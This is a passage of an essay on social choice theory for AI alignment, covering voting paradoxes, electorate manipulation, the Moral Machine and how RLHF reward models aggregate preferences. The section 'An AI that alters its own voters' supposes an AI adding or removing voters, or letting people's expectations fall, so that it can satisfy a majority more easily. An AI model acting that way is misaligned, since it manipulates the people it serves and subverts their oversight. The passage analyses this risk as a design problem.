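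Such lies can also backfire. Suppose each voter gives two points to their first choice among the three original options, one to their second and none to their third. The 1,000 humans then give the river 1,150 points, the farms 1,100 and the data centre 750. If between 51 and 349 of the farms' 450 supporters falsely put the river last, the farms win. If all 450 do it, the data centre, their last choice, wins.

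An AI therefore can't assume that ballots are honest. Inferring them from behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because people who know what the AI is watching can change what they do. But the theorem does not show that useful lies are common or easy to find, and a voter usually needs to know how the others will vote to find one. In a mixed electorate, this favours some kinds of voter over others. A fish cannot misreport its preferences, though its proxy can. A group of 601 copies of a digital mind could work out the most useful false ballots and divide them among themselves without needing to trust anyone.

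### The doctrinal paradox

Besides a ranking of options, the AI needs consistent answers to questions of fact and principle. In 1986 Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager pointed out a difficulty that arises in courts. Suppose a farmer sues the AI's operator for failing to deliver water. The operator must pay if and only if there was a valid contract and the operator broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the operator break it? | Must the operator pay? |
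|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a valid contract, that the operator broke it, and that the operator need not pay. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that other voting rules also have this problem. If a rule accepts every consistent set of individual judgments, treats all voters alike, and decides each question in the same way from the answers to that question alone, it will sometimes fail to give a complete and consistent set of answers to connected questions like these.

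This makes it dangerous to write an AI's rulebook by voting on one clause at a time. Two thirds of the voters might agree that the AI must always supply the farms with water, two thirds that it must never let the river fall below a certain level, and two thirds that a dry year will not provide enough water for both. If each third rejects a different claim, no voter contradicts herself, but the AI has instructions it cannot carry out in a dry year and could cite a rule to justify whatever it does.

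The paradox doesn't arise for a single question, or for questions with no logical connection. The court could also vote only on the premises, the first two questions, and deduce the answer to the third. The operator would then have to pay although two of the three judges think otherwise. Or the court could vote only on payment, in which case the operator wins but the court has no agreed reason. Whoever decides which questions count as premises may thus decide the case. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a broader point that fits this well: combining people's views moves the moral decisions elsewhere, often out of sight, and does not replace them. (This is Kevin Baum again.)

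### When preferences lie along a line

The oldest way to avoid cycles is to ask a question on which they cannot arise. Suppose the AI asks only how much of the river's water to divert. Each voter has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, pairwise majority voting always gives a ranking. The winner is the ideal amount of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other. With an even number, a designer can add an imaginary voter to prevent inconsistencies, but then has to choose that voter's preferences.

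Taking the median also removes a common reason to lie. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10 that also works for sluice gates. Three people want the AI to open 3, 6 and 6 of the ten gates. If the AI takes the average, it opens 5, and the first person can lower this to 4 by asking for none. If it takes the median, it opens 6 whether or not she lies.

The humans' preferences over the three original options are not single-peaked along any line. If they were, nobody would rank the middle option last, but some of the humans rank the farms last, some the river and some the data centre. *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau 2014) makes the same observation about the three-voter version of the cycle. A designer cannot fix this by choosing a different voting rule, because *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei 2025) classifies single-peakedness as a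 property of the ballots. Discussion may help, since the encyclopedia cites some evidence that people who deliberate together sometimes come closer to agreeing on how to order the options along a line, even if they still disagree about which is best.

Fish and digital minds cannot easily join that discussion. The fish care about the depth and temperature of the water, the farmers about its timing, and the digital minds about cooling. The choice therefore has several dimensions, and McKelvey's theorem applies. Even if preferences fell on a single line, the median would give a consistent answer that may not be fair. If 4,000 fish want no water diverted and 1,000 humans want some, the median position is to divert none.

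### Points for each place

The Borda count always gives a ranking because it adds up points, but it violates independence, since the points for the farms and the river depend on where voters place the data centre. On the humans' honest ballots, it chooses the wild river even though 650 of the 1,000 prefer the farms.

The Borda count is also easy to manipulate by adding options. Suppose the AI adds a second farm plan that is identical to the first except for an uglier canal, so that everybody ranks it just below the first. With four options, each voter now gives three points to their first choice, two to their second, one to their third and none to their last. The original farm plan gets 2,100 points and the wild river 1,500, so the original plan moves from second place to first because of an option that nobody prefers to it. Whoever writes the list of options can therefore win a Borda count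 by copying options, much as an owner can win a majority vote by copying voters. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* warns that near-duplicates may be common when the options are a chatbot's possible answers.

Borda's method does not require anyone to measure how strongly a fish feels, which seems an advantage in a mixed electorate. But it treats every step down a ranking as equally large. For a fish, the step from a wild river to a drained one may mean death, while for some of the humans it means a small change in food prices. The method also gives a lot of weight to second choices, including the fish's, which is uncertain.

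### Lotteries over the options

If the farms, the river and the data centre beat one another in a cycle, perhaps it is fairest to choose among them by chance. The simplest lottery draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, which gives the farms a 45% chance, the river 35% and the data centre 20%. No voter gains by lying about their preferences. But the lottery ignores all rankings below first place, and it can pick an option that almost everyone else detests.

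Maximal lotteries, which Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s, use the majority margins instead. One lottery beats another if, averaged over many draws from each, its option gets more votes than the other's. A lottery is maximal if no other lottery beats it. For the humans, the maximal lottery gives the farms a 60% chance, the river 10% and the data centre 30%. Against the farms, for instance, the 10% chance of the river loses 30 votes on average (a tenth of 300), and the 30% chance of the data centre gains 30 (three tenths of 100), so the lottery ties with the farms. It also ties with the river and with the data centre. If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. Adding the uglier canal would not change the probabilities, because the original farm plan does at least as well against every rival.

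This seems the best of the rules that use only rankings, at least for small decisions that recur, such as which of several reasonable answers a chatbot gives to a contested question. It is much less attractive for a decision like draining a river, because people have to live with the result of a single draw. They would also need some way to check that the AI had not rigged the result.

Maximal lotteries don't require comparing a fish's feelings with a human's, but they are as vulnerable to copying as majority rule. When the owner of the data centre runs 601 copies of a digital mind, the data centre becomes the Condorcet winner and its chance of being chosen rises from 30% to 100%. If a ballot is drawn at random instead, the same copies raise the data centre's chance only from 20% to 50%.

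### Acting only on large majorities

An AI could also wait for broad agreement, as it would under CEV. A high enough threshold makes cycles impossible. In a cycle of three options, a voter with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so the three majorities average at most two thirds of the electorate and cannot all exceed it. The humans' majorities of 650, 800 and 550 average exactly two thirds. Similarly, if three claims in a rulebook cannot all be true, they cannot each have the support of more than two thirds of consistent voters.

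But the threshold has to rise with the number of options. Four options can form a cycle in which each beats the next with three quarters of the vote, and an AI that considered 100 policies would need more than 99% agreement to be sure of avoiding cycles. At that threshold, 1% of voters can block any change. Gibbard found something similar when he relaxed Arrow's second condition so that only the group's strict preferences had to be consistent. Apart from dictatorship, every rule that met the other conditions gave a veto to each member of some group.

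With a two-thirds threshold, the vote among humans establishes only that the river is better than the data centre. The vote of the full electorate establishes nothing, because its largest majority, even when indifferent voters are excluded, is the 62% who prefer the river to the farms. The more kinds of being an electorate contains, the less they are likely to agree on, so an AI that waits for broad agreement will mostly leave things as they are.

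### Comparing strengths of preference

The remaining escape is to count how much each voter cares. Suppose the humans score the options from 0 to 10.

| Group | Number | Farms (A) | Wild river (B) | Data centre (C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farms first | 450 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| River first | 350 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Data centre first | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5,500 | 5,300 | 2,700 |

The farms win, and there is no cycle because totals always form a ranking. But each person's scores show only how her own preferences compare with one another. If the 350 who put the river first doubled all their scores, the new numbers would describe their preferences just as well, and the river would win by 8,800 to 5,500.

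This is why Sen found that measuring the strength of each voter's preferences is not enough to escape Arrow's result. It must also be possible to compare that strength between voters. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. Harsanyi's theorem does not remove the difficulty, because it does not determine how much weight each person's preferences should have.

One way to try to avoid the problem is to ask voters for grades, such as "good" or "poor", and rank the options by their median grade. This meets versions of all Arrow's conditions, and Arrow acknowledged the possibility late in life. It works only if voters mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards may differ widely, the grades give no more information than rankings do, and a theorem closely related to Arrow's applies.

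Rough comparisons between humans seem reasonable, because people have similar bodies and needs. They make such judgments whenever they give up a seat to someone who looks ill. Baum points out, however, that some people hold values they refuse to trade for anything, so an AI might find infinitely strong preferences that conflict. It could cap the strength of these preferences, but that would misrepresent what those people believe.

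The comparison is much less certain for fish. A fish that pushes through a heavy door to reach cool water shows how much it wants the water compared with other things it wants, but not compared with what a farmer wants. Suppose the 4,000 fish would score the river 10, the farms 3 and the data centre 0 on their own scale. The river then overtakes the farms if one fish point is worth more than 1/140 of a human point. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for salmon is eight times that, but its range starts at zero. Researchers can at least debate evidence from nerves, behaviour and evolutionary history.

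A digital mind may give us less evidence of how strongly it feels, even though we can inspect more of it. Baum suggests that designers might read an AI's values from its source code, perhaps very precisely. But a mind built to maximise a score would make the same choices if its builder multiplied every score by 1,000, so the size of the numbers is not evidence of how strongly it feels, if it feels at all. The value of a digital mind's point on the human scale could still decide the vote. If 6,000 digital minds already existed and each scored the data centre 10 and the other options 0, the data centre would win against the combined scores of humans and salmon once a digital mind's point was worth about 0.08 of a human point. Nobody can say whether the true figure is zero, one or a thousand. The exception is a faithful emulation of a human brain, which a designer could reasonably put on the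 human scale.

Strength of preference therefore seems usable among humans and, with great caution, between humans and fish, but not yet for most digital minds. A designer who uses rankings instead still has to weigh one being's preferences against another's. Giving each being one vote counts a digital mind's faint preference as much as a farmer's fear of losing his livelihood, and the designer has no better evidence for that weighting than for any other.

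## When the decision changes who is there to vote

All these counting rules assume a fixed set of voters, but an AI that acts on a vote may change who is there for the next one. In the river example, the fish have so far survived whichever option the AI chose. Suppose instead they survive only if the river stays wild. Each option then leaves a different population, which approves of the option that produced it.

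| Option chosen | Who is there afterwards | Vote against its strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Farms (A) | 1,000 humans and 2,000 new people | Beats the data centre by 2,450–550 |
| Wild river (B) | 1,000 humans and 4,000 fish | Beats the farms by 4,350–650 |
| Data centre (C) | 1,000 humans and 6,000 digital minds | Beats the wild river by 6,200–800 |

If the AI's only instruction is to choose something most voters will approve of afterwards, it can do whatever it likes. Telling it to choose the option with the highest approval does not help much. The data centre would win with 88.6%, but an AI that preferred the farms could settle 4,000 people there instead of 2,000 and reach 89%.

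The farms are also approved only because the fish die. If the fish survived irrigation, they would vote alongside the humans and the new people, and the wild river would win by 4,350 votes to 2,650.

Something similar happened in Boston. *The Curley Effect* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2005) describes how James Michael Curley, four times mayor, used wasteful redistribution to his poor Irish constituents and inflammatory rhetoric to encourage richer residents to leave. The city stagnated, but Curley kept winning elections because many who would have voted against him had gone. He won real majorities, but they were poor evidence that his policies had been good for the people who lived in Boston when he took office.

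### Which voters to count, and when

A designer can try to prevent this by fixing in advance whose votes count. The table compares four rules, assuming that fish have standing and that no digital minds are running yet.

| Who votes | Electorate in the river example | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive when the AI decides | Humans and fish | Wild river |
| Everyone who will be alive afterwards under every option | Humans | None (cycle) |
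| Everyone who will be alive afterwards under at least one option | All 13,000 | Data centre |
| Everyone alive at each moment, with a new vote before each action | Humans and fish at first | Wild river at first |

If only those alive at the time of a decision can vote, any supporters the AI creates through its choice arrive too late to vote on that decision. But anyone can still gain votes by changing the population beforehand. If the owner of the data centre starts the 6,000 digital minds a week early, they can vote, and the data centre beats the wild river by 6,200 to 4,800.

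The second rule is worse because it denies a vote to the beings with the most to lose. The fish can't vote because two of the three options would kill them. Whoever writes the list of options could take the vote from any group by adding an option that would kill its members, even if nobody would ever choose it. A designer could avoid this by counting everyone who would be alive at some point under every option. That would include the fish, who are already alive, and the electorate here would be the same as under the first rule.

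The third rule resembles Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, which counts everyone whom any possible decision might affect. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that this is the only coherent reading of the principle. In the river case, this way of counting includes both the 2,000 people and the 6,000 digital minds, although they can never exist together. It also favours plans that would support large populations. If the farm plan supported 7,000 people instead of 2,000, it would beat both the wild river and the data centre.

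Moret proposes the fourth rule for Sentientist CEV, under which the AI always acts on the extrapolated wishes of all sentient beings that exist at the time. If its action brings new beings into existence, it adds their wishes before deciding what to do next. He rejects the instruction to satisfy everyone who will exist after the action, because the AI could then create a vast number of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfy those wishes, and neglect everybody else. Under his rule, the beings who already exist decide which new ones to create. He expects them to avoid creating minds whose wishes they would find worthless, because they will foresee that new minds will share control of the AI.

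This depends on the voters being as well informed as extrapolation is meant to make them. Ordinary voters might not look so far ahead, and a majority that did might see a chance to create allies. Suppose only humans have standing and the river is now wild. The humans vote by 650 to 350 to irrigate, and 2,000 people arrive. Later somebody proposes switching to the data centre, which 550 of the original 1,000 humans prefer to the farms. The proposal fails by 2,450 to 550. None of the original voters has changed their mind, but the first decision has ended the cycle by bringing in voters who support the farms.

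Moret's rule also protects new beings only once they exist, so some victims of a cruel simulation would suffer before their wishes made the AI stop it. If a simple majority controlled the AI, that majority could vote to kill its opponents, who would then be unable to vote on later decisions.

For a single decision, it seems best to count as voters those alive when the AI starts considering it, before anyone has had much reason to change the population. This gives no vote to those who arrive later, so the AI should also prefer decisions that they could reverse.

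### Baum's taxonomy of manipulation

Changing the population is one of many ways to rig a vote. Seth Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024) defines manipulation as any action that alters society's combined values and so produces a decision the manipulator prefers. In his first example, someone wants an AI to adopt a particular ethical view and sets out to kill everybody who holds a different one. If they succeed, an AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive will find that everyone agrees and act on that view.

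In the river example, a supporter of the farms could succeed with much less violence. If only humans vote, driving away 101 of the 350 voters who put the wild river first is enough. The farms then beat the data centre by 450 to 449 and the wild river by 650 to 249.

Baum sorts manipulations by whether they affect standing, measurement or aggregation. He also separates manipulation by design, which changes the rules built into the system, from manipulation by implementation, which leaves the rules alone and changes the population or its values. He gives these examples:

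| | By design | By implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Give standing only to allies | Kill rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to assimilate |
| Aggregation | Gerrymander | None |

The last cell is empty because Baum treats any change in how the system combines values as a change of design, even if a hacker makes it after the system is in use.

Designers can rig the vote most easily, because they choose the rule for who counts as a voter and several rules are defensible. A designer might include every being that holds moral values, only those alive now, or only those who meet some moral standard. She can work out which rule would produce the result she wants, adopt it, and defend it with respectable arguments. Baum compares this to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to look legitimate. The manipulation would be hard to prove, because an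 honest designer might have chosen the same rule.

Outsiders can hack the system, feed it misleading data or persuade its designers to change it. They can also change the population whose values it follows. Baum imagines two countries, one that invests in AI and one that invests in weapons. The first builds a powerful AI and gives standing to every living human. The second then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the killers' values. He thinks states would seldom kill on this scale to influence an ordinary system, but might do so to control a superintelligent one. They might also miscalculate the harm to themselves. Governments considered waging nuclear war for decades before anyone discovered nuclear winter, which would harm the attacker too.

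Past killings can bias a vote even if nobody intended them to. Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would probably make up a much larger share of humanity, and perhaps a large majority in the Americas, if colonisers had not committed genocide against them. (Imported diseases make it hard to say how much larger.) Indigenous peoples also tend to place more intrinsic value on non-humans and future generations than other populations do. The killings may therefore lead an AI that counts only living people's votes to give less weight to both, and Baum says this amounts to accepting that might makes right.

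Birth rates can also shift a vote, though far more slowly than copying AI voters would. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of particular groups in many countries.

### An AI that alters its own voters

Most of the manipulators Baum describes are people, but an AI could have its own reason to alter the electorate. If its goal is to do what the majority wants, it can succeed either by changing what it does or by changing the majority, and the second may be easier.

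Suppose that an AI finds irrigation the simplest policy to carry out, and that the 1,000 humans and 4,000 fish can all vote. Irrigating the farms loses to keeping the river wild by 4,350 votes to 650. The AI could reverse this by adding 3,701 voters who favour the farms or by removing 3,701 who favour the river. It would need to persuade only 1,851 voters, because each one who changes sides takes a vote from the river and gives one to the farms. But it can't persuade fish, and only 350 of the river's supporters are human, so it couldn't win without adding or removing voters.

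The AI would have a reason to change the electorate if doing so made its goal easier to achieve, even if it didn't dislike fish or want power for its own sake. It might not even have to change anyone's opinion of the options. Baum mentions Gabriel's discussion of poor people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less. If giving people what they wanted was difficult, an AI could let their expectations fall until they were content with what they had.

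One safeguard is to judge each action by the ballots that voters would have cast before the AI began to influence them. The AI then gains nothing by changing their minds about the river after it has started planning. But an AI that makes thousands of decisions could use one to shape the ballots for the next. The safeguard therefore works better if the AI also has no stake in how later votes turn out, which is difficult to arrange for a system meant to pursue long-term plans.

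### Telling good manipulation from bad

Under Baum's broad definition, some manipulation is good. Teaching ethics changes people's values, and the campaign for women's suffrage changed who could vote. A designer who wants to block only harmful manipulation needs a standard for telling the harmful kind from the good.

Baum argues that the standard cannot come from society's combined values, because it helps to determine what those values are. Suppose the AI irrigates the farms, the fish die, and somebody asks whether killing them was a legitimate way to change the electorate. If the remaining 3,000 humans and new people vote according to whether they prefer the farms to the wild river, they will approve by 2,650 to 350. Including the fish would reverse the result. Anyone who consults the voters must first decide whether the dead fish still count, which is the question at issue.

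He considers three ways to judge a manipulation. One is to ask whether an existing social choice process, such as a democratic legislature, has permitted or banned it. Another is to ask whether it improves the rules for standing, measurement or aggregation. The third is to apply an ethical theory that doesn't depend on anyone's votes.

If standing belongs to all living adults, killing passes the second test, because the dead have no standing and the killer has therefore excluded nobody who was entitled to vote. Killing fails the first test wherever a democratic process has outlawed it. In a dictatorship no such process exists, so killing can fail only the third test. Baum concludes that AI ethics should not rely entirely on social choice.

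A defender of voting could reply that the AI should ask the voters as they were before the manipulation. The designer could keep a fixed register of everyone with standing on a certain date and how they rank the options. If somebody later kills the 4,000 fish, the fish's ballots stay in the count and the wild river still wins, so killing them gains no votes. Creating 6,000 digital minds gains none either, because they are not on the register. In Baum's example of the two countries, the victims' values would still count after the attack.

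Within about a century, nearly all the humans on a fixed register of voters would be dead, and nearly everyone alive would be missing from it. The designer could update the register by adding new beings gradually and removing those who die naturally, while keeping the ballots of anyone killed to influence a vote. But somebody would have to decide which deaths were natural and which new beings to admit. The starting date also matters, since a register opened today would preserve the effects of every earlier massacre.

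A register therefore doesn't refute Baum's argument, because its date and the rules for updating it are moral decisions that its voters haven't made. But it makes those decisions much harder to exploit, as long as the designer makes them before anyone knows what the votes will be about.

The designer could also give voters rights that no majority can override, by forbidding the AI to kill, sterilise or deceive them. This protects existing voters from removal better than a register does, because a register preserves a voter's ballot without forbidding the AI to kill her. It doesn't stop anyone from creating new voters, which may violate nobody's rights, so it would need to be combined with a register or a limit on copying.

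Persuasion is the hardest case for a list of rights. Baum regards open argument as essential to democracy because people don't start life with settled moral views. He contrasts it with disinformation, propaganda and forced "re-education". An AI could obey a ban on lying and still choose, for each voter, the true facts most likely to persuade her. Extrapolating people's wishes, as CEV does, might correct for some of this selective persuasion, but it would not restore the votes of people who have died.

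Anyone who adds rights of this kind accepts Baum's main point, since the rights' authority comes from outside the vote. He goes further and suggests an AI that mainly maximises total experienced well-being and follows society's choices wherever this would not reduce the total much. People would keep much of their control, and the AI would refuse to carry out a massacre that made the world much worse. But he admits that this system might also be manipulated, for instance by someone altering how much sentient beings could feel. A short list of rights seems the safer addition to a vote, because people who disagree about what well-being is can still agree that nobody should win by killing the other side.

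### When voters join or stay away

Electorates also change without manipulation, as people are born, die or stay at home. A voting rule can respond to these changes in strange ways even when every ballot is honest. Researchers have studied two conditions that would prevent this.

The first is reinforcement, which *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) calls consistency. If two separate groups would each choose the same option, they should also choose it when they vote together. If there are ties, the winners of the joint vote should be exactly the options that win in both groups. No rule can satisfy reinforcement and also choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a short proof by Zwicker, which works for six residents of the river valley and three newcomers.

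| Ranking | Residents | Newcomers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C over A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C over A over B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B over A over C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The residents' preferences form a balanced cycle. Suppose the rule chooses the wild river (B) for them, perhaps tied with other options. It also chooses the river for the newcomers, because the river beats the farms (A) by two votes to one and the data centre (C) by three to none. Reinforcement then requires the river to win when all nine vote together. But the farms are now the Condorcet winner, because they beat both the river and the data centre by five votes to four. The rule therefore can't choose the river for the residents. Renaming the options gives the same contradiction for the farms and the data centre, so the rule can't choose any of the three options for the residents.

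An AI that always follows the Condorcet winner could manipulate the result without changing any ballots, by deciding whether two communities vote together or separately.

Young and Levenglick showed that the two principles are compatible if both are suitably interpreted. Kemeny's rule is then the only rule that satisfies them along with neutrality and the Pareto condition. It chooses the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise comparisons on the voters' ballots. It avoids the contradiction because reinforcement now applies to whole rankings instead of winners. The residents have three equally good rankings, none of which is the newcomers' best ranking, so reinforcement doesn't constrain the joint vote. For the original 1,000 humans, Kemeny's rule ranks the farms first, the river second and the data centre third. Someone who cares only about which option the AI carries out may find this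 solution rather technical.

The second condition is participation, which requires that nobody does better by staying at home than by voting. A violation is called a no-show paradox. The encyclopedia gives an example with 11 voters and a runoff between the two options with the most first-place votes.

| Ranking | Everyone votes | Two voters stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| A over B over C | 4 | 2 |
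| B over C over A | 3 | 3 |
| C over A over B | 1 | 1 |
| C over B over A | 3 | 3 |
| Final round | C beats A by 7–4 | B beats C by 5–4 |

The two absent voters rank the data centre last. Their votes would put the farms into the final round, where the data centre would beat them. If the two stay at home, the river reaches the final round instead and beats the data centre, a result they prefer.

Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options and at least 25 voters, every rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner has this problem. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (Brandt, Geist and Peters, 2016) reduced the number of voters to 12, using software that tests logical formulas. The software also found a rule for four options that avoids the paradox with up to 11 voters, so 12 is the lowest possible number.

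They give a simpler proof for maximin, a rule that chooses the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. It starts with six voters and four options, A to D. If maximin chooses A or B, adding a seventh voter who ranks them A, B, C, D makes C win. If it chooses C or D, adding a seventh voter with the opposite ranking makes B win. In both cases, the seventh voter would have preferred the result without their vote.

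Duddy (2014) shows that the paradox can take an extreme form. When there are at least four options and voters may be indifferent between some of them, under every rule that follows Condorcet's principle, adding a ballot will sometimes make the option it ranks first lose and will sometimes make the option it ranks last win.

Moulin also proved that maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties avoids the no-show paradox when there are only three options, so the AI could use it for the three river options. Adding a dam as a fourth option would remove that guarantee. If the AI inferred everyone's ballot, nobody could abstain, but the problem would return whenever somebody asked to be counted as a voter, and a proxy who wanted the best for the fish might sometimes have to argue against letting them vote.

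The Borda count satisfies both conditions, given a fixed order for breaking ties. When two groups vote together, the AI adds their points, so an option that leads in both groups also leads overall. A new voter gives more points to the options she prefers, so her ballot can't help an option she likes less overtake the current winner. A designer who expects the electorate to keep changing therefore has a reason to use the Borda count. However, it sometimes fails to choose a Condorcet winner, and anyone who can add near-duplicate options can sway the result.

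## Whose preferences present AI systems collect, and how they count them

Engineers have already built AI systems that collect preferences from thousands or even millions of people and combine them into decisions. One of the largest dealt with self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

Moral Machine was a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. In each of 13 dilemmas, the visitor chose which of two groups the car should sacrifice. The groups might include a pregnant woman, a male athlete, a doctor or a dog. The site's makers wanted to learn how people judge such cases, but Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used the answers to build a system that could choose for the car.

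The electorate was 1,303,778 people who had used the site and made 18,254,285 comparisons between them. Nobody had selected these people to represent a population. The system turns their answers into a decision rule in three steps:

1. It describes each outcome by 23 features, such as the number of elderly women involved and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
2. For each voter, it finds the weights on those features that best explain the voter's choices, allowing for some random error. The weighted sum of an outcome's features is its score for that voter.
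3. It averages the 1.3 million sets of weights into one.

In an emergency, the car would use the averaged weights to score the outcomes still possible and choose the one with the highest score. The researchers do the averaging in advance because the car has only a split second to decide. They intend the system only for cases that neither better driving nor the law can settle.

When a single set of weights represents everybody, the car's choice of voting rule hardly matters. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the highest-scoring outcome is an acceptable winner under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method by defining one option as better than another if a majority prefers it, and finds that the same option wins.

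The agreement comes from the averaging and not from the voters, so this isn't really a way around Arrow's theorem. Suppose the system had given the 1,000 humans by the river the 0-to-10 scores used earlier to compare strengths of preference. The farms average 5.5 and the data centre 2.7, from which the system's model of random error would predict that 99.7% of people prefer the farms. In fact, 550 of the 1,000 prefer the data centre. The cycle disappears because averaging removes the information about who disagrees with whom.

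The averaging did much less damage on the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices with those of a Borda count on rankings sampled from the individual voters' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of tests with two options and 95.1% of tests with ten. With two options, a Borda count is a majority vote, so in those tests the system nearly always chose what a majority of the modelled voters wanted.

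It is less clear whether the modelled voters resembled the real ones. The researchers could not check, because they did not know how the 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma. Voters had answered an average of about 14 questions, fewer than the 23 weights the system had to estimate for each of them. In a simulation with only ten weights per voter, the system's winner matched the winner under the voters' true preferences 84.3% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92.4% of the time when each made 100.

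A smaller electorate can give more detailed and better-informed answers. Some of the same researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, volunteers, employees and representatives of the receiving organisations. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. These voters knew the subject well, but the people who eat the food had a say only through the organisations that serve them. Freedman and colleagues, in a project on kidney exchange, asked 289 online workers to compare eight types of patient. They used the answers only to break ties between plans that matched equally many patients with donors, which seems a sensible limit on the influence of people with no special stake in the result.

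### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what the averaging does when two groups disagree. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone within a group has identical preferences. Each group's weights then form an arrow of length one, and the angle between the arrows measures how much the groups disagree. The average points between the two arrows, but closer to the majority's. The minority wins a disputed choice only if the average is close enough to its own arrow.

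The table applies their model to a minority of 30%, assuming that everyone reports honestly and that the choices the car faces are spread evenly in all directions.

| Share of choices on which the groups disagree | Share of those that the minority wins |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it does worst when it disagrees most.

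If people can misreport their preferences, the minority may win nothing. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average report matches its true preferences. When the groups are close in size and nearly opposed, neither settles on a report, because each can always gain by changing its report in response to the other's. Whenever they settle, the majority wins every dispute. Its members don't need to coordinate, because each can work out the same exaggeration from the size of the groups and the direction of the average.

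A separate majority vote on each dilemma would give the same result, because 70% of voters who always vote together will outvote the other 30% every time. Averaging honest reports therefore gives a minority more influence than majority rule does, but this advantage disappears once people vote strategically. Using the median of each weight instead of the average removes the reason to lie, but then the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

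The car could instead use the weights of one person chosen at random. Nobody would gain by lying, and the minority would win 30% of disputes on average. Critics of such lotteries think they leave too much to chance. Both groups would win sometimes if the car drew a new person for each accident, but if there were a single draw for a whole fleet, every car would use the same person's weights in every accident.

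### When each message counts as a vote

The Moral Machine system averages one set of weights per person, however many questions each person answers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had no such safeguard, so the Twitter users who wrote to it most outweighed everyone else. Baum reports that Microsoft then had to work out how to give standing to a more appropriate mix of people.

Developers of later chatbots control the electorate much more closely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows two answers to a person called an annotator, who picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to build a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

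*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) notes that annotators may be laypeople or experts, and that developers often find them through crowdwork platforms. OpenAI reported in 2022 that it had hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and that most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Millions of people used the systems that followed. If a developer pools annotators' answers, someone who judges 1,000 pairs of responses has ten times the weight of someone who judges 100.

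### How reward models count votes

Developers usually build the reward model as if all the comparisons came from one slightly erratic person. If answer *a* has score *s*(*a*), the model assumes that this person prefers *a* to *b* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(*s*(*b*) − *s*(*a*))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the choice more predictable. The developer picks the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely.

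Real annotators disagree, so this imaginary person's preferences have to combine theirs. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would, provided that annotators compare every pair equally often. A Borda count is equivalent to ranking options by their average win rate against the others. When the scores fit best, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. Answers with higher scores have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by observed win rate.

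If the 1,000 humans by the river were annotators, the wild river would win 35% of its comparisons with the farms and 80% of those with the data centre, an average of 57.5%. The farms would average 55% and the data centre 37.5%. The reward model would therefore give the wild river the highest score, as the Borda count did.

The result changes if the developer shows annotators only some of the pairs. With one of the three pairs missing, the scores can fit the other two perfectly, and which pair is missing determines the winner.

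| Pair that annotators never see | Option with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Farms and data centre | Farms |
| Farms and wild river | Wild river |
| Wild river and data centre | Data centre |

A developer who chooses which pairs of answers people compare can have as much power as a chairman who sets the order of votes. The developer can have this power without intending to, since the pairs may just be answers that an earlier version of the chatbot happened to produce.

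Siththaranjan and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college to illustrate a different problem. Most of its users are from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons of its answers teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

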